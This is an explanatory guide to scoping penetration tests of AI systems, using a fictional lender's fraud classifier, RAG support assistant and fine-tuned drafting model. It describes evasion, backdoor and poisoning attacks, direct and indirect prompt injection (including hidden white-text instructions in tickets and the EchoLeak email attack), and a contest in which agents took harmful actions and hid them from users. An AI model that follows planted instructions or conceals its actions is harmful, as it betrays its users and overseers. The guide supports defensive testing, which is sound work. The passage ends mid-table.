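# Scoping a Penetration Test of an AI System: Model Type, Training-Time Attacks and Production Retraining

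## What a penetration test of an AI system is, and why its scope needs extra decisions

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break a system's security and show the consequences. Companies and public bodies have long commissioned these tests for networks and web applications, and now commission them for AI systems too. An AI system's behaviour depends on what a model has learned from data as well as on rules that a programmer wrote. Before any penetration test, the client and tester agree what the tester may attack, by what means and at what risk of damage. For an AI system, they also have to decide whether the tester may change what the model learns, which seldom comes up in an ordinary network test.

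The basic terms come from *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies as Special Publication 800-115. It defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. The four phases are planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the parties set rules and goals, and management records its approval. During discovery, testers gather information about the target and compare it with known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those vulnerabilities, and they return to discovery when they gain access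 that lets them examine more of the target. Reporting takes place alongside the other three phases. Because testers often use real attacks on live systems and data, they may damage a system or put it out of service. Scarfone and colleagues warn that experience reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The scope of a test is the agreed list of systems, data and attack types that it includes and excludes. Scarfone and colleagues want that list to be specific. For example, a client that considers its payroll database too critical for a given kind of test should put the database's name and network address on an exclusion list. The client should also state prohibited activities clearly enough that nobody has to interpret them. The rules of engagement are the agreed conditions for the test: its times and limits, the people to contact, the events that stop it and the handling of data. Breaking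 into a computer normally violates the client's own policies, so the rules of engagement also authorise the team to do it within the stated limits, without asking each time.

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. The 2008 guide has no glossary entry for the term, but it uses scenarios to describe much of the same information. Testers playing an outsider start with little more than a range of network addresses, while those playing a malicious insider start with the access and knowledge of an ordinary employee or, for some tests, an administrator. The choice of scenario affects the result, since an employee may quickly compromise a system that resists an outsider.

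### Penetration testing and AI red teaming

Many organisations that test AI systems use the term "red teaming" instead of "penetration testing", and its meaning varies. In computer security, a red team simulates an adversary so that defenders can learn how to protect a system in real operation. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), red teaming in AI also covers attempts to draw harmful content out of a model, including content that may damage users' mental health. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, uses the term both for attacks by human experts and for an automated setup in which one model writes attacks, another receives them and a judge assesses the replies.

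A penetration test is usually narrower than AI red teaming. Penetration testers start with a boundary and an attacker, and check whether that attacker can get past the controls in the time available. Red teams often start with an unwanted behaviour and search for any input that produces it, even if the behaviour would be of no use to an intruder.

The security and AI communities have also worked largely apart. Sinha and colleagues recorded the stages of work described in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, all from an earlier systematic review. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team would normally agree its scope and rules. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since researchers may leave out the paperwork, but a client cannot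 assume that a team skilled in one kind of work knows the other.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming. Their opponents hold that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software, that AI flaws need their own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Either way, there is a strong case for testing the model and the systems around it together, because a real attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the model or a badly configured server.

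Client and tester also need to agree what counts as a successful attack. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes that an attacker has penetrated an AI system when they make it behave in a way that defeats one of its operational objectives, by a route that is feasible under a stated threat model. Its example is an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant follows them and downgrades a serious incident, although nobody has stolen a password or altered a server. The proposal is supported by a worked example rather than an experiment, and it only helps a client that has written down what each system is for. It does keep ordinary mistakes out of the findings. If a chatbot misquotes a fee without an attacker's involvement, that is a quality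 problem, and it becomes a penetration-test finding only if an attacker can cause the error.

### A lender with three AI systems

Consider a fictional lender that hires an outside firm for a 21-day test. It runs three AI systems.

System A is a fraud classifier, a model that gives each payment a fraud score. Every week the lender retrains it on the last 90 days of analyst-labelled payments, a total of 900,000 records. The analysts marked 4,500 of these (0.5%) as fraud.

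System B is a support assistant. A generative model running on an outside provider's computers writes its answers. The lender keeps 40,000 passages in a vector store, a database that holds passages as lists of numbers so that a search can find those with similar meaning. For each question, the system fetches the closest passages and sends them to the model with the question. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

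System C drafts replies to customers. It uses an open-weight model, whose developer has published the learned numbers for anyone to download, and the lender runs it on its own machines. Every 30 days the lender fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The lender uses 20,000 past tickets that customers rated helpful.

### From training to retraining

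A model learns a large set of numbers called weights. To train it, a program takes an example, computes the model's output, measures how far the output is from the desired answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. The program repeats this across the whole dataset. For System A, the desired answer is the analyst's label.

Generative models go through more stages. A developer first pre-trains the model to predict the next fragment of text, using a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on fewer, better-chosen examples. The lender fine-tunes the model for System C itself, whereas the provider controls the training of the model behind System B.

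During deployment, the model turns inputs into outputs, and its weights don't change. Retrieval doesn't change the weights either. It only adds text to the input, so the lender can change System B's answers overnight by editing a passage. Retraining then produces new weights from newer data. Today's labelled payments, for example, help train next week's System A. Replies that began as System C's drafts may be rated well and become training examples. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs, or users' reactions to them, become data for its later training.

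Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by where they fall in this sequence. Their March 2025 edition appears to be the current one: the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which an analyst updated in May 2026, still describes it. A training-time attack changes what a model learns, through its data, labels, code or weights. A deployment-time attack works on a model in use and leaves the weights unchanged. (For generative models the taxonomy has "inference-time" instead, with the same meaning.)

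| Stage | At the lender | What the attacker must control | Class of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Outside developers set the original weights behind Systems B and C | Text that the developer collects, or the model that it supplies | Training-time |
| Fine-tuning | 20,000 tickets adjust System C every 30 days | Tickets or customer ratings | Training-time |
| Training and retraining | 900,000 payments set System A's weights every week | Payment records, labels or training code | Training-time |
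| Use | Each system turns inputs into outputs | Only the inputs | Deployment-time |
| Retrieval | System B fetches passages for each question | Passages in the vector store | Deployment-time |

The attack in the last row belongs to deployment because the model's weights never change and the lender can delete the planted passage. This is true even if the passage stays in the vector store for months.

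Backdoor attacks fall on both sides of this division. A backdoor is misbehaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Usually, the attacker first tampers with training data and later presents the trigger to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among attacks on predictive models such as System A, only backdoors require control of both the training data and the finished model's inputs. If the lender lets testers submit payments but gives them no access to records or labels, they can try to get a fraudulent payment past the classifier, but they cannot test such a backdoor from start to finish.

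The taxonomy also supplies the parts of a threat model, which are the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The goal may be to disrupt a service, corrupt its results, extract private information or, with generative models, get round limits on use. Knowledge runs from "white-box", where the attacker knows the model and its training data in full, to "black-box", where they know little or nothing and can only use the system as a customer would. For System A, the lender might specify a fraudster who holds ordinary accounts, can send payments and see which ones go through, and wants a stolen card to pass. If the fraudster also has an accomplice among the analysts, the threat model includes control of labels, and the test needs a different permission even though System A's model and the fraudster's goal are unchanged.

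Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional security taxonomies. A full scope for the lender therefore includes passwords, servers and interfaces, as in a conventional penetration test, as well as the AI-specific items.

### Variable behaviour and lasting effects

Two properties of AI systems create most of the new scoping questions. The first is that their behaviour varies from run to run. A generative model commonly chooses each fragment of text partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work when repeated. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list other sources of variation, including the wording of the prompt, the order of retrieved passages, the model version and the sampling settings that control this randomness. They regard a single surprising output as weak evidence unless the tester can tie it to a feasible attack and a real consequence. They call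 for repeated runs, an estimated success rate and a record of the conditions.

The number of attempts belongs in the scope because testers can easily miss an attack that only works occasionally. If an attack works on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing it. Twenty attempts give about a 64% chance of finding it, and reaching 95% takes about 60. If the rules of engagement cap the testers at twenty queries per attack, a clean result is only weak evidence that the system resists attacks that succeed this rarely.

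System A varies for another reason. A classifier of this kind normally gives the same payment the same score until its weights change, but the lender replaces them three times in the 21 days. A weakness that the testers find on day 5 may be gone by day 12, or a new one may have appeared, so they need to record which version of the model each attempt reached.

The other property is persistence, meaning that an attack can remain in what a model has learned. The 2008 guide's template for rules of engagement covers the files that testers create or modify, and what must happen to them after testing. An administrator can usually delete a file or restore the old copy, but nobody can open a model's weights and delete one thing it has learned. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to remove the influence of particular records. Exact methods retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved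 state, while approximate methods adjust the weights with less computation but weaker guarantees. They also cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, so System C's next monthly update might not remove one.

Conventional testing offers partial precedents for both. Exploits that depend on precise timing can also fail several times before they work, and Sinha and colleagues point to long-lived flaws in processors and internet routing that engineers cannot simply patch. But those routing flaws existed before any test, whereas a test that poisons a model causes the damage itself. The lender would keep using the poisoned model to score payments or draft replies after the testers had left.

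An obvious precaution is to attack an isolated copy of the model and its pipeline that serves no users and feeds nothing back to production. However, Scarfone and colleagues caution that test and production environments usually differ somewhat, so testers can miss vulnerabilities. How much realism to give up for safety depends on the client's risk appetite, which is the kind and amount of harm it will accept from the test in exchange for the findings. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of risk appetite because it depends too much on the application.

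### The decisions and their order

Before drafting the final scope, the lender and its testers establish what kind of model each system contains. They list the AI assets, such as weights, training data and the vector store, and choose which to include in the test. They find out who can authorise an attack on each asset. They decide whether to permit training-time attacks, and then whether the test may touch production retraining and feedback loops.

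The order matters because each answer narrows the next. If the parties don't yet know that System B relies on a hosted model, they may list weights that the lender does not hold. They need the list to tell whose consent is required, and the lender cannot consent on the provider's behalf. Permission for a training-time attack is useless if whoever gives it lacks the authority to consent, or if the lender never trains the system.

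Suppose the lender simply wrote "no data poisoning" into the contract before deciding anything else about the scope. Its testers would comply, and would send System A a few hundred odd-looking payments to probe its scores. Analysts might then label those payments as part of their normal work, and the next weekly retraining would include them, although nobody had agreed that the test could change the model.

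## Establishing what kind of model is being tested

A client and its testers can identify the kind of system they have by asking what goes into the model, what comes out, who or what acts on the output, whether the system retrieves documents, who hosts the weights, and whether the model can call tools, meaning other programs that fetch information or carry out actions. The product's name is a poor guide because companies use "chatbot" and "assistant" for systems that differ in most of these respects.

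The model's inputs and outputs show whether it is a classifier or a generative model. Who or what acts on the output matters because a person may catch a bad answer, whereas payment software acts on a bad score immediately. Retrieval gives an attacker another way to feed input to the model, and access to tools increases what the attacker can gain. How the model is hosted limits the access the client can give testers. The security blogger devansh's *AI pentest scoping playbook* lists dozens more questions, including whether the client has fine-tuned the model, whether testers can query it directly or only through the application, and whether it keeps a memory.

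| Question | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in? | A payment record | A customer's question and retrieved passages | A customer's ticket |
| What comes out? | A fraud score | An answer in text | A draft reply |
| Who acts on it? | Payment software, which passes or stops the payment | The customer | A member of staff, who edits and sends the draft |
| Does it retrieve documents? | No | Yes | No |
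| Can it call tools? | No | No | No |
| Who hosts the weights? | The lender | An outside provider | The lender |
| Type | Classifier | Generative model with RAG | Fine-tuned generative model |

### Attacks on classifiers

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. With full access to a neural network, a tester can calculate its gradient, which shows how the model's score would change if each field changed slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that helps the attacker, pulling it back whenever the total change exceeds a fixed limit.

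A tester without the weights must learn about the model from queries. If the system returns scores, the tester can make small changes to the input and see which way the score moves. If it returns only decisions, the tester finds an input just across the boundary between two decisions and works along that boundary towards the original input. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But a fraudster who sends hundreds of strange payments may trigger other controls, so the test should also check whether the lender notices and stops them.

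Another option is to train a substitute model, attack that and try the results on the real one. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains the substitute on the probabilities that the target returns, then runs 50 steps of PGD against the substitute. As a control, it also tries random changes of the same maximum size. If those fool the target just as often, PGD has added nothing, and the finding is that the model is fragile.

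Researchers often report an attack success rate, which *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) defines as the share of altered inputs that the model gets wrong. For fraud, this rate overstates how often an attack would work, because a fraudster can choose the amount and timing of a payment but cannot rewrite the account's history, and some altered records could not exist.

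*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi et al., 2026) measured how much difference this makes. It tested models on four public datasets of payments and loans, and the clearest result came from a neural network that predicts whether borrowers on the lending platform Lending Club will default. The test set was about 26,800 loans, a fifth of a 10% sample drawn from 1.34 million. The attack, a form of PGD with full access to the model, took ten steps and could change each field by at most 0.1 after rescaling. The counts are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

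When the attack could change any field and impossible records were discarded afterwards, such as a loan whose monthly instalment did not match its amount, interest rate and term, an average of only 3.7 successful attacks survived. Recalculating the instalment after every step raised the average to 2,071.0. Also barring the attack from fields that a borrower cannot change raised it to 2,832.3. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions in total in both runs with recalculation, but the restriction kept it away from fields where its changes made the record invalid. A tester who had only filtered the results at the end would have reported that the model was nearly immune.

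On a dataset of online transactions, the same restriction cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3, because the model relied heavily on fields outside the attacker's control. The lender therefore can't assume that either result applies to System A. The study also ignores the attacker's financial cost for each change, and it counts any changed prediction as a success, including one that makes a good loan look bad. For System A, an attack should count as successful only if a payment on a stolen card passes and a fraudster could really have sent it.

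The kind of classifier also affects which attacks testers can use. Many fraud systems use decision trees, which have no gradient to follow, so Zeng and colleagues had to use black-box searches on their tree model. If System A uses trees, its testers will need similar searches or methods designed for trees, even if the lender gives them full access.

Testers should try several kinds of attack. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) attacked only the fields that loan applicants can alter. Training a model against one gradient-based attack protected it well against other gradient-based attacks, but much less against random corruption of the fields. Testers should also spend some time on crude attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images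 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of gradient calculations.

Model extraction means querying a model to learn about the model itself, often by training a copy on its answers. A sensible measure of success is how often the copy matches the original on new inputs, given an agreed number of queries. The main danger for the lender is that a fraudster could practise on the copy without sending any more payments.

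Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If the lender gives the testers equal numbers of records that were and were not in the data, guessing would be right half the time, so success means doing clearly better than that. A correct answer for System A would reveal that somebody's payment passed through the lender in a certain 90-day period. The correct answers also change each week, when about 70,000 of the 900,000 records drop out of the training data.

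### Attacks on generative models

A generative model receives its developer's instructions, the user's words and any retrieved text as one sequence. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the testing firm NVISO, explains that the model cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should trust from the rest. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In the direct form, the user types something that makes the model break its rules. NVISO describes a team that ran automated tests on a chatbot, using known tricks for extracting its hidden instructions. Two days after launch, a user extracted them with a variation the tests did not include.

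*AI security testing*, from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) AI Exchange, describes a testing procedure. Testers collect known attacks, adapt them to the system and pair each one with a way to detect success. For example, they might ask for a customer's phone number and search the reply for digits. They send attacks through the same interface and filters as production traffic, vary the wording and run the test several times. They test long conversations separately, because a model that refuses a request on the first turn may comply by the tenth.

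When an attack works, the tester still needs to show its consequence. A rude poem from System B is outside the system's purpose, but if System B offers a customer an interest rate that the lender doesn't provide, the lender may face a dispute over whether it has to honor the offer.

The second risk is disclosure of sensitive data, which may come from the training data, the hidden instructions or retrieved text. Generative models can invent convincing account numbers, so testers should check any apparent leak against real records before counting it as a success. This matters especially for System C, which may have memorised parts of the 20,000 tickets used for fine-tuning.

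Unsafe output handling occurs when other software uses the model's output without checking that it is safe. If System B's web page treats answers as code instead of plain text, an attacker who gets the model to write a script may be able to run it in a customer's browser. The test succeeds when the script runs. If the page displays the script as text, the model has still produced unsafe output, but the application has prevented the attack.

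RAG also allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document that the system later retrieves for another person's question. The attack succeeds only if the search retrieves the planted passage and the model follows the instructions in it. If the search retrieves the passage for 10% of relevant questions and the model follows the instructions in 5% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 0.5% of relevant questions.

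System C is open to indirect injection even though it retrieves nothing, because a customer writes the ticket and a member of staff uses the draft. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a support ticket containing white text on a white background, which the model would read but a person would overlook.

The largest recent measurement of indirect injection comes from a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In each scenario, a user gave the model an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the model had taken the harmful action and a second model judged that the final reply concealed it from the user.

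After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By task, the rate was 4.82% when models called specialised tools, 3.13% when they operated a computer through its screen and 2.51% when they wrote code. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results.

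These figures are a poor forecast for any particular system. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause, which would be unusual for a real attacker. But the organisers counted every attempt not submitted for judging as a failure, including early drafts, which lowers the success rate. Participants also varied in skill and effort, and model versions change quickly. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The lender would need to test the exact version behind System B.

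### Agents and their four layers

An agent is a system in which a generative model chooses steps and uses tools to carry them out. Prompt injection is more serious in an agent because it can lead to a payment or a deleted file. In tool misuse, the attacker makes the agent call a tool that it should not, or call a permitted tool with harmful inputs, such as the wrong account number. The attack counts as successful only if the tool carries out the action, because a later control may still block the call.

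Some agents also keep persistent memory. An attacker can use one session to plant an instruction that affects another weeks later. The weights haven't changed, so this is still a deployment-time attack, but a test that starts afresh for every attempt will miss it. The rules of engagement should allow for a second session and specify who clears the memory afterwards.

OWASP AI Exchange divides the scope of an agent penetration test into four layers.

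| Layer | What testers attack |
|---|---|
| Model reasoning | The agent's goals and decisions, through prompt injection or deceptive content |
| Tool execution | Checks on which tools the agent may call and with what details |
| Infrastructure | Gateways, passwords, keys and logs, including whether the agent can suppress or alter its own logs |
| Communication between agents | Messages, identities and the trust that one agent places in another |

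The guide recommends sending forged tool calls directly to the access controls, without involving the model. Testing only through conversation would make it hard to tell whether the model or the access controls blocked a request. If the model refuses to issue a refund but the refund tool accepts a forged request, the lender has been relying on the model to prevent improper refunds. An instruction such as "never refund more than £100" offers little protection if it exists only in the model's prompt. The guide also calls for testers to report any layer they did not test. An agent that works alone sends no messages to other agents, so its testers can mark the fourth layer as not applicable.

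### How much access to give the testers

Grey-box access falls between black-box access (only what a customer has) and white-box access (everything about the model). It might include the model's architecture, a list of its input fields or data similar to its training data.

| Access | What it costs | What a result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Many queries, and days spent discovering things that the client already knows | Whether an outsider could succeed with this much effort |
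| Grey-box | Staff time to prepare and protect the material | Whether a well-informed outsider or a former employee could succeed |
| White-box | Specialist testers and secure handling of the client's most sensitive assets | Whether the weakness exists under conditions close to the worst case |

A successful black-box attack is persuasive because the testers had no inside knowledge, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the lender's testers have 21 days and a fraudster may have a year. White-box access partly makes up for the shorter time. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have often published defences after weak tests, and that stronger attacks then broke them.

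OWASP AI Exchange says testers may skip white-box evasion if the attacker is unlikely to obtain the weights. That makes sense if the client wants to know whether one particular attacker would succeed. If the client wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, coverage matters more than realism, particularly in a short test or where a single failure would be expensive. Realism matters more when the client is testing its own monitoring. A white-box search can run entirely on the testers' machines, so the lender would see no suspicious payments.

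For System A, the lender could allow a white-box search and then have the testers replay the best few payments with only a customer's access. The lender can't supply the weights behind System B, but it can supply the hidden instructions and the retrieval settings. For System C, anybody can download the original model, so an outsider could prepare attacks on it with full access and then try them on the lender's version. This makes white-box testing of the original realistic as well as thorough.

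### How many attempts to make

The type of system also determines how many attempts the testers need and whether repeating one is useful. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers therefore need at least 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed if it works 1% of the time.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
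|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | More than 99.9% | 34 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The top and third rows use the highest and lowest rates from the injection contest. Testers with a budget large enough to almost certainly break the weakest model in the contest would fail to break the strongest more than half the time.

The same formula shows how to interpret a test with no successes. If the true rate were 1%, testers would see no successes in 300 attempts only about 5% of the time. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1%, but not that it is zero. An attack with a 0.5% success rate would produce the same result 22% of the time, and an attacker who tried it 1,000 times would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

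This limit applies only to the attacks the testers tried, on the version and settings they tested. An attack they didn't try could work every time. The limit also depends on how they divided the attempts. If they ran ten attacks 30 times each, the average rate across that mix is below about 1%, but any one of the ten could still work up to 9.5% of the time.

Attempts are not always independent. The clearest case is a classifier that always gives the same payment the same score. Sending one payment to System A 300 times counts as one trial, so its testers need different payments. Setting a generative model to choose the most likely text every time creates a similar problem. NVISO notes that this setting makes results easier to reproduce, but the model can still break its rules when someone changes the prompt.

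Similar attacks also tend to succeed or fail together. In the injection contest, 63 successful attacks were slight variations on one template, in which the attacker told the model it was in a simulation. If 300 attempts come from ten templates, they may provide little more information than ten independent trials. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *r* is the correlation within groups. With 30 attempts per template and a correlation of 0.3, 300 attempts are equivalent to about 31 independent ones, so if none succeed, the tester can only conclude that the success rate is below about 9%.

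Attempts are also not independent when testers can see why one failed and improve the next. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested eight models in 215 scenarios with an automated attacker that could revise its approach up to five times in all. Of 1,017 successful attacks, 64.8% worked on the first attempt and 82.0% within two. These percentages exclude attacks that never succeeded, including any that would have worked only with more tries than the limit allowed, so they don't show that a few attempts are enough.

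In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to attack an email assistant, teams that eventually succeeded averaged between 89 and 506 submissions before their first success, depending on the defence. For the defence that averaged 89, the standard deviation was 426. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be close to the average. The much larger value suggests that some teams or tasks had far better odds than others, and that no single success probability *p* describes them all.

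Attempts that share a conversation or memory are not independent either, and the odds of success may change if the system blocks an account after several failures. Testers should start a fresh session for each attempt unless they mean to test memory. A ten-turn conversation counts as one attempt.

The client and testers should also decide whether an attack has to work once or reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes how a measured success rate can fall sharply when a prompt must pass ten evaluations instead of one. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. A reader who sees only one of these figures may badly misjudge the danger. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends reporting each attack's average over repeated runs. But a single success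 is enough to matter if the lender could not reverse the harm, as when a customer's records are published.

For System A, the testers should focus on varied, feasible payments and limit each black-box search to perhaps 1,000 queries. For System B, they might choose ten serious attacks and run each 299 times. At ten seconds each, those 2,990 runs would take a little over eight hours, if the provider's limits allow it. They can run the same number against System C on the lender's own machines.

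### When a hybrid is scoped as a plain chatbot

If the lender had skipped the six questions and described System B as a customer chatbot, the testers would have typed 300 hostile prompts into the chat window. If none worked, they could correctly have reported a success rate below about 1% for attacks of that kind. But they would not have planted instructions in a passage or checked whether the search returns passages that a particular customer should not see. devansh lists testing the model but not the document store as a common scoping mistake.

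The description can also go out of date. If the lender later allowed System B to change repayment dates, the system would become an agent, and an attack that used to produce a wrong answer could alter a customer's loan. The earlier test results would not cover the checks on that new tool.

The same label would cause a different problem for System C. The testers would probably log in as staff and type prompts into the drafting screen. But a hostile customer can only send a ticket, so the testers should submit their attacks as tickets and look at the drafts that staff receive.

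## Listing the AI assets and deciding which are included

Once the lender knows what kind of model each system contains, it can list the assets that affect the model's output or record it. Some look like ordinary office files, such as a spreadsheet of 500 test questions that the lender may use to decide whether a new model goes live.

One way to build the list is to trace a real output from each system backwards. An answer from System B came from the provider's model, which received a system prompt (hidden instructions written by the lender's developers), the customer's question and a few passages from the vector store. An embedding model had produced the store's embeddings (lists of numbers) from text. A nightly program had collected that text from the lender's help pages and from files that an insurance partner sends. Tracing the answer forwards leads to the logs.

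Doing the same for a fraud score and a draft reply adds several more assets. The model registry stores each version of a model, and the lender deploys new versions from it. Analysts mark payments as fraudulent or genuine in a labelling tool. Evaluation sets are records that the lender keeps out of training and uses to check a new model before release.

For each asset, the lender records the owner, the location, who can write to it, whose data it holds and how to restore it. The list of writers needs the most care, because the official access list shows only some of them. For example, customers wrote much of the text in System C's tickets but have no account on the file store that holds them.

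EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025, in effect let anybody who could email a victim write to one of Copilot's document sources. Copilot is an office assistant that retrieves text from a user's emails and files. *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) describes how an attacker could email hidden instructions to a victim and wait for Copilot to retrieve them. The attack could then send out data from the victim's email, chats and stored files without the victim clicking on anything.

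The entry for restoring an asset should describe a method that somebody has tried. For example, an old copy of the vector store works only with the embedding model that produced it, since two embedding models give unrelated numbers for the same passage. If the lender has changed embedding models since the last backup, it has to embed all 40,000 passages again.

| Asset | Owner and location | Who can write to it | Whose data it holds | How to restore it |
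|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A's weights | Fraud team; model registry | Weekly retraining program, two engineers | Patterns learned from customers' payments | Deploy an earlier version |
| Weights behind System B | Outside provider; its own computers | Provider | Provider's training data | Only the provider can |
| System C's weights | Support engineers; registry and two servers | Monthly fine-tuning program | Patterns learned from customers' tickets | Deploy an earlier version, or fine-tune the published model again |
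| Model registry | Platform team; lender's cloud account | Both training programs, six engineers | Every saved version of A and C | Nightly backup |
| System prompts for B and C | Support engineers; code repository | Eight developers | None | Return to an earlier version |
| Vector store | Support engineers; lender's cloud account | Nightly indexing program | Staff names, internal procedures | Rebuild from the document sources |
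| Embedding model | Outside developer; lender runs a copy | Platform engineers | None known | Download the same version again |
| Document sources | Content team's editing system; partner's file feed | 30 editors, the partner | Staff names, partner's documents | Page history; partner sends files again |
| System A's training data | Fraud team; data warehouse | Payment software, analysts and, indirectly, anyone who makes a payment | Customers and payees | Daily backup |
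| System C's fine-tuning data | Support team; file store | Monthly export and, indirectly, customers | Customers | Monthly copy |
| Labelling tool | Fraud team; lender's web server | 25 analysts | Customers and payees | Nightly backup |
| Evaluation sets | Model-risk team; separate file store | Three staff | Customers | Dated copies |
| Logs | Security team; logging service | All three systems | Customers' questions, tickets and payments | Daily copy; anything later is lost |
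| Agent memory | None at present | Nobody | None | Not applicable |

The last row is empty but stays in the table to show that somebody checked. If System B later starts keeping information about customers between conversations, the lender will have to fill in the row.

### OWASP's tests by component

The lender can check its list of AI assets against OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 to November 2025 and describes the guide as a method for testing the application, model, data and infrastructure layers. OWASP's file listing contains 32 tests, of which 14 cover the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, so the tests may change.

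The guide's threat-modelling part divides an AI system into components, using names from Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). Google's *SAIF risk map components* defines these components and groups them into data, infrastructure, model and application. The lender can make a checklist by matching the components to the titles of OWASP's tests.

| Google's component | OWASP tests that fit it | Assets at the lender |
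|---|---|---|
| Data sources and training data | Training-data exposure; poisoned training sets | Payments and tickets |
| Training, tuning and evaluation | Fine-tuning poisoning | Training programs, labels and evaluation sets |
| Model frameworks and code | Supply-chain tampering | Training code and downloaded software |
| Data and model storage | Theft of a model during development | Registry and file stores |
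| Model serving | Resource exhaustion | Servers for A and C |
| The model | Evasion; membership inference; inversion | Weights |
| Input and output handling | Prompt injection; unsafe outputs | System prompts and filters |
| Application and agent | Limits on agent behaviour; plugin boundaries | System B's web page; no agents at present |

This checklist has no component specific to retrieval, and Google defines data sources as places that supply data for possible use in training. A client that listed only the assets on Google's map could therefore miss the vector store, the embedding model and the help pages behind System B. OWASP's guide includes a test for embedding manipulation, but the test is listed under the application layer.

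Some of OWASP's 32 tests cover quality problems, such as content bias, hallucinations and over-reliance on AI. These problems belong in a penetration test only if an attacker can cause them.

### Permission to read, to write and to attack the host

A contract that only lists the vector store as "in scope" doesn't specify what testers may do to it. Read permission lets them see an asset's contents, write permission lets them add, change or delete contents, and host permission lets them attack the software that stores or serves the asset, for example by exploiting an unpatched server. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that the weaknesses in OWASP's web application testing guide still apply after a company adds AI to an application.

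The lender can grant each permission without the other two:

- **Read only.** Testers may read System C's fine-tuning tickets on the lender's machines, to check whether the model repeats them. They may not add a ticket or attack the file store.
- **Write only.** Testers receive an editor's account that can submit new help pages but cannot open the vector store. They may not attack the editing system itself.
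- **Host only.** Testers may try to break into a copy of the labelling tool that contains invented payments. They may not look at real payments or change a real label.

Attackers often have write-only access. For example, someone who can get a page into a document collection may be unable to see what else is in it.

Permission to attack a host needs a limit, because a tester who takes over a server can usually read and write everything on it. For the model registry, the rules of engagement could let testers prove access by listing the names of the saved models. Downloading a model would need read permission, and replacing one would need write permission. Without this limit, testers who broke into the registry could replace a saved model with their own file, and the lender could end up using that file to score payments.

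### Testing the vector store layer by layer

The vector store needs all three permissions at different points. The OWASP AI Exchange divides a penetration test of a RAG system into five layers.

| Layer | What testers attack | A failure at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Connections to document sources, and programs that open PDF and Office files | A malicious PDF takes over the program that reads it |
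| Indexing | How the system splits, embeds and stores text, and who can write to the index | A page enters the index without review |
| Retrieval | Permission checks and ranking when a question arrives | A customer's search returns a staff procedure |
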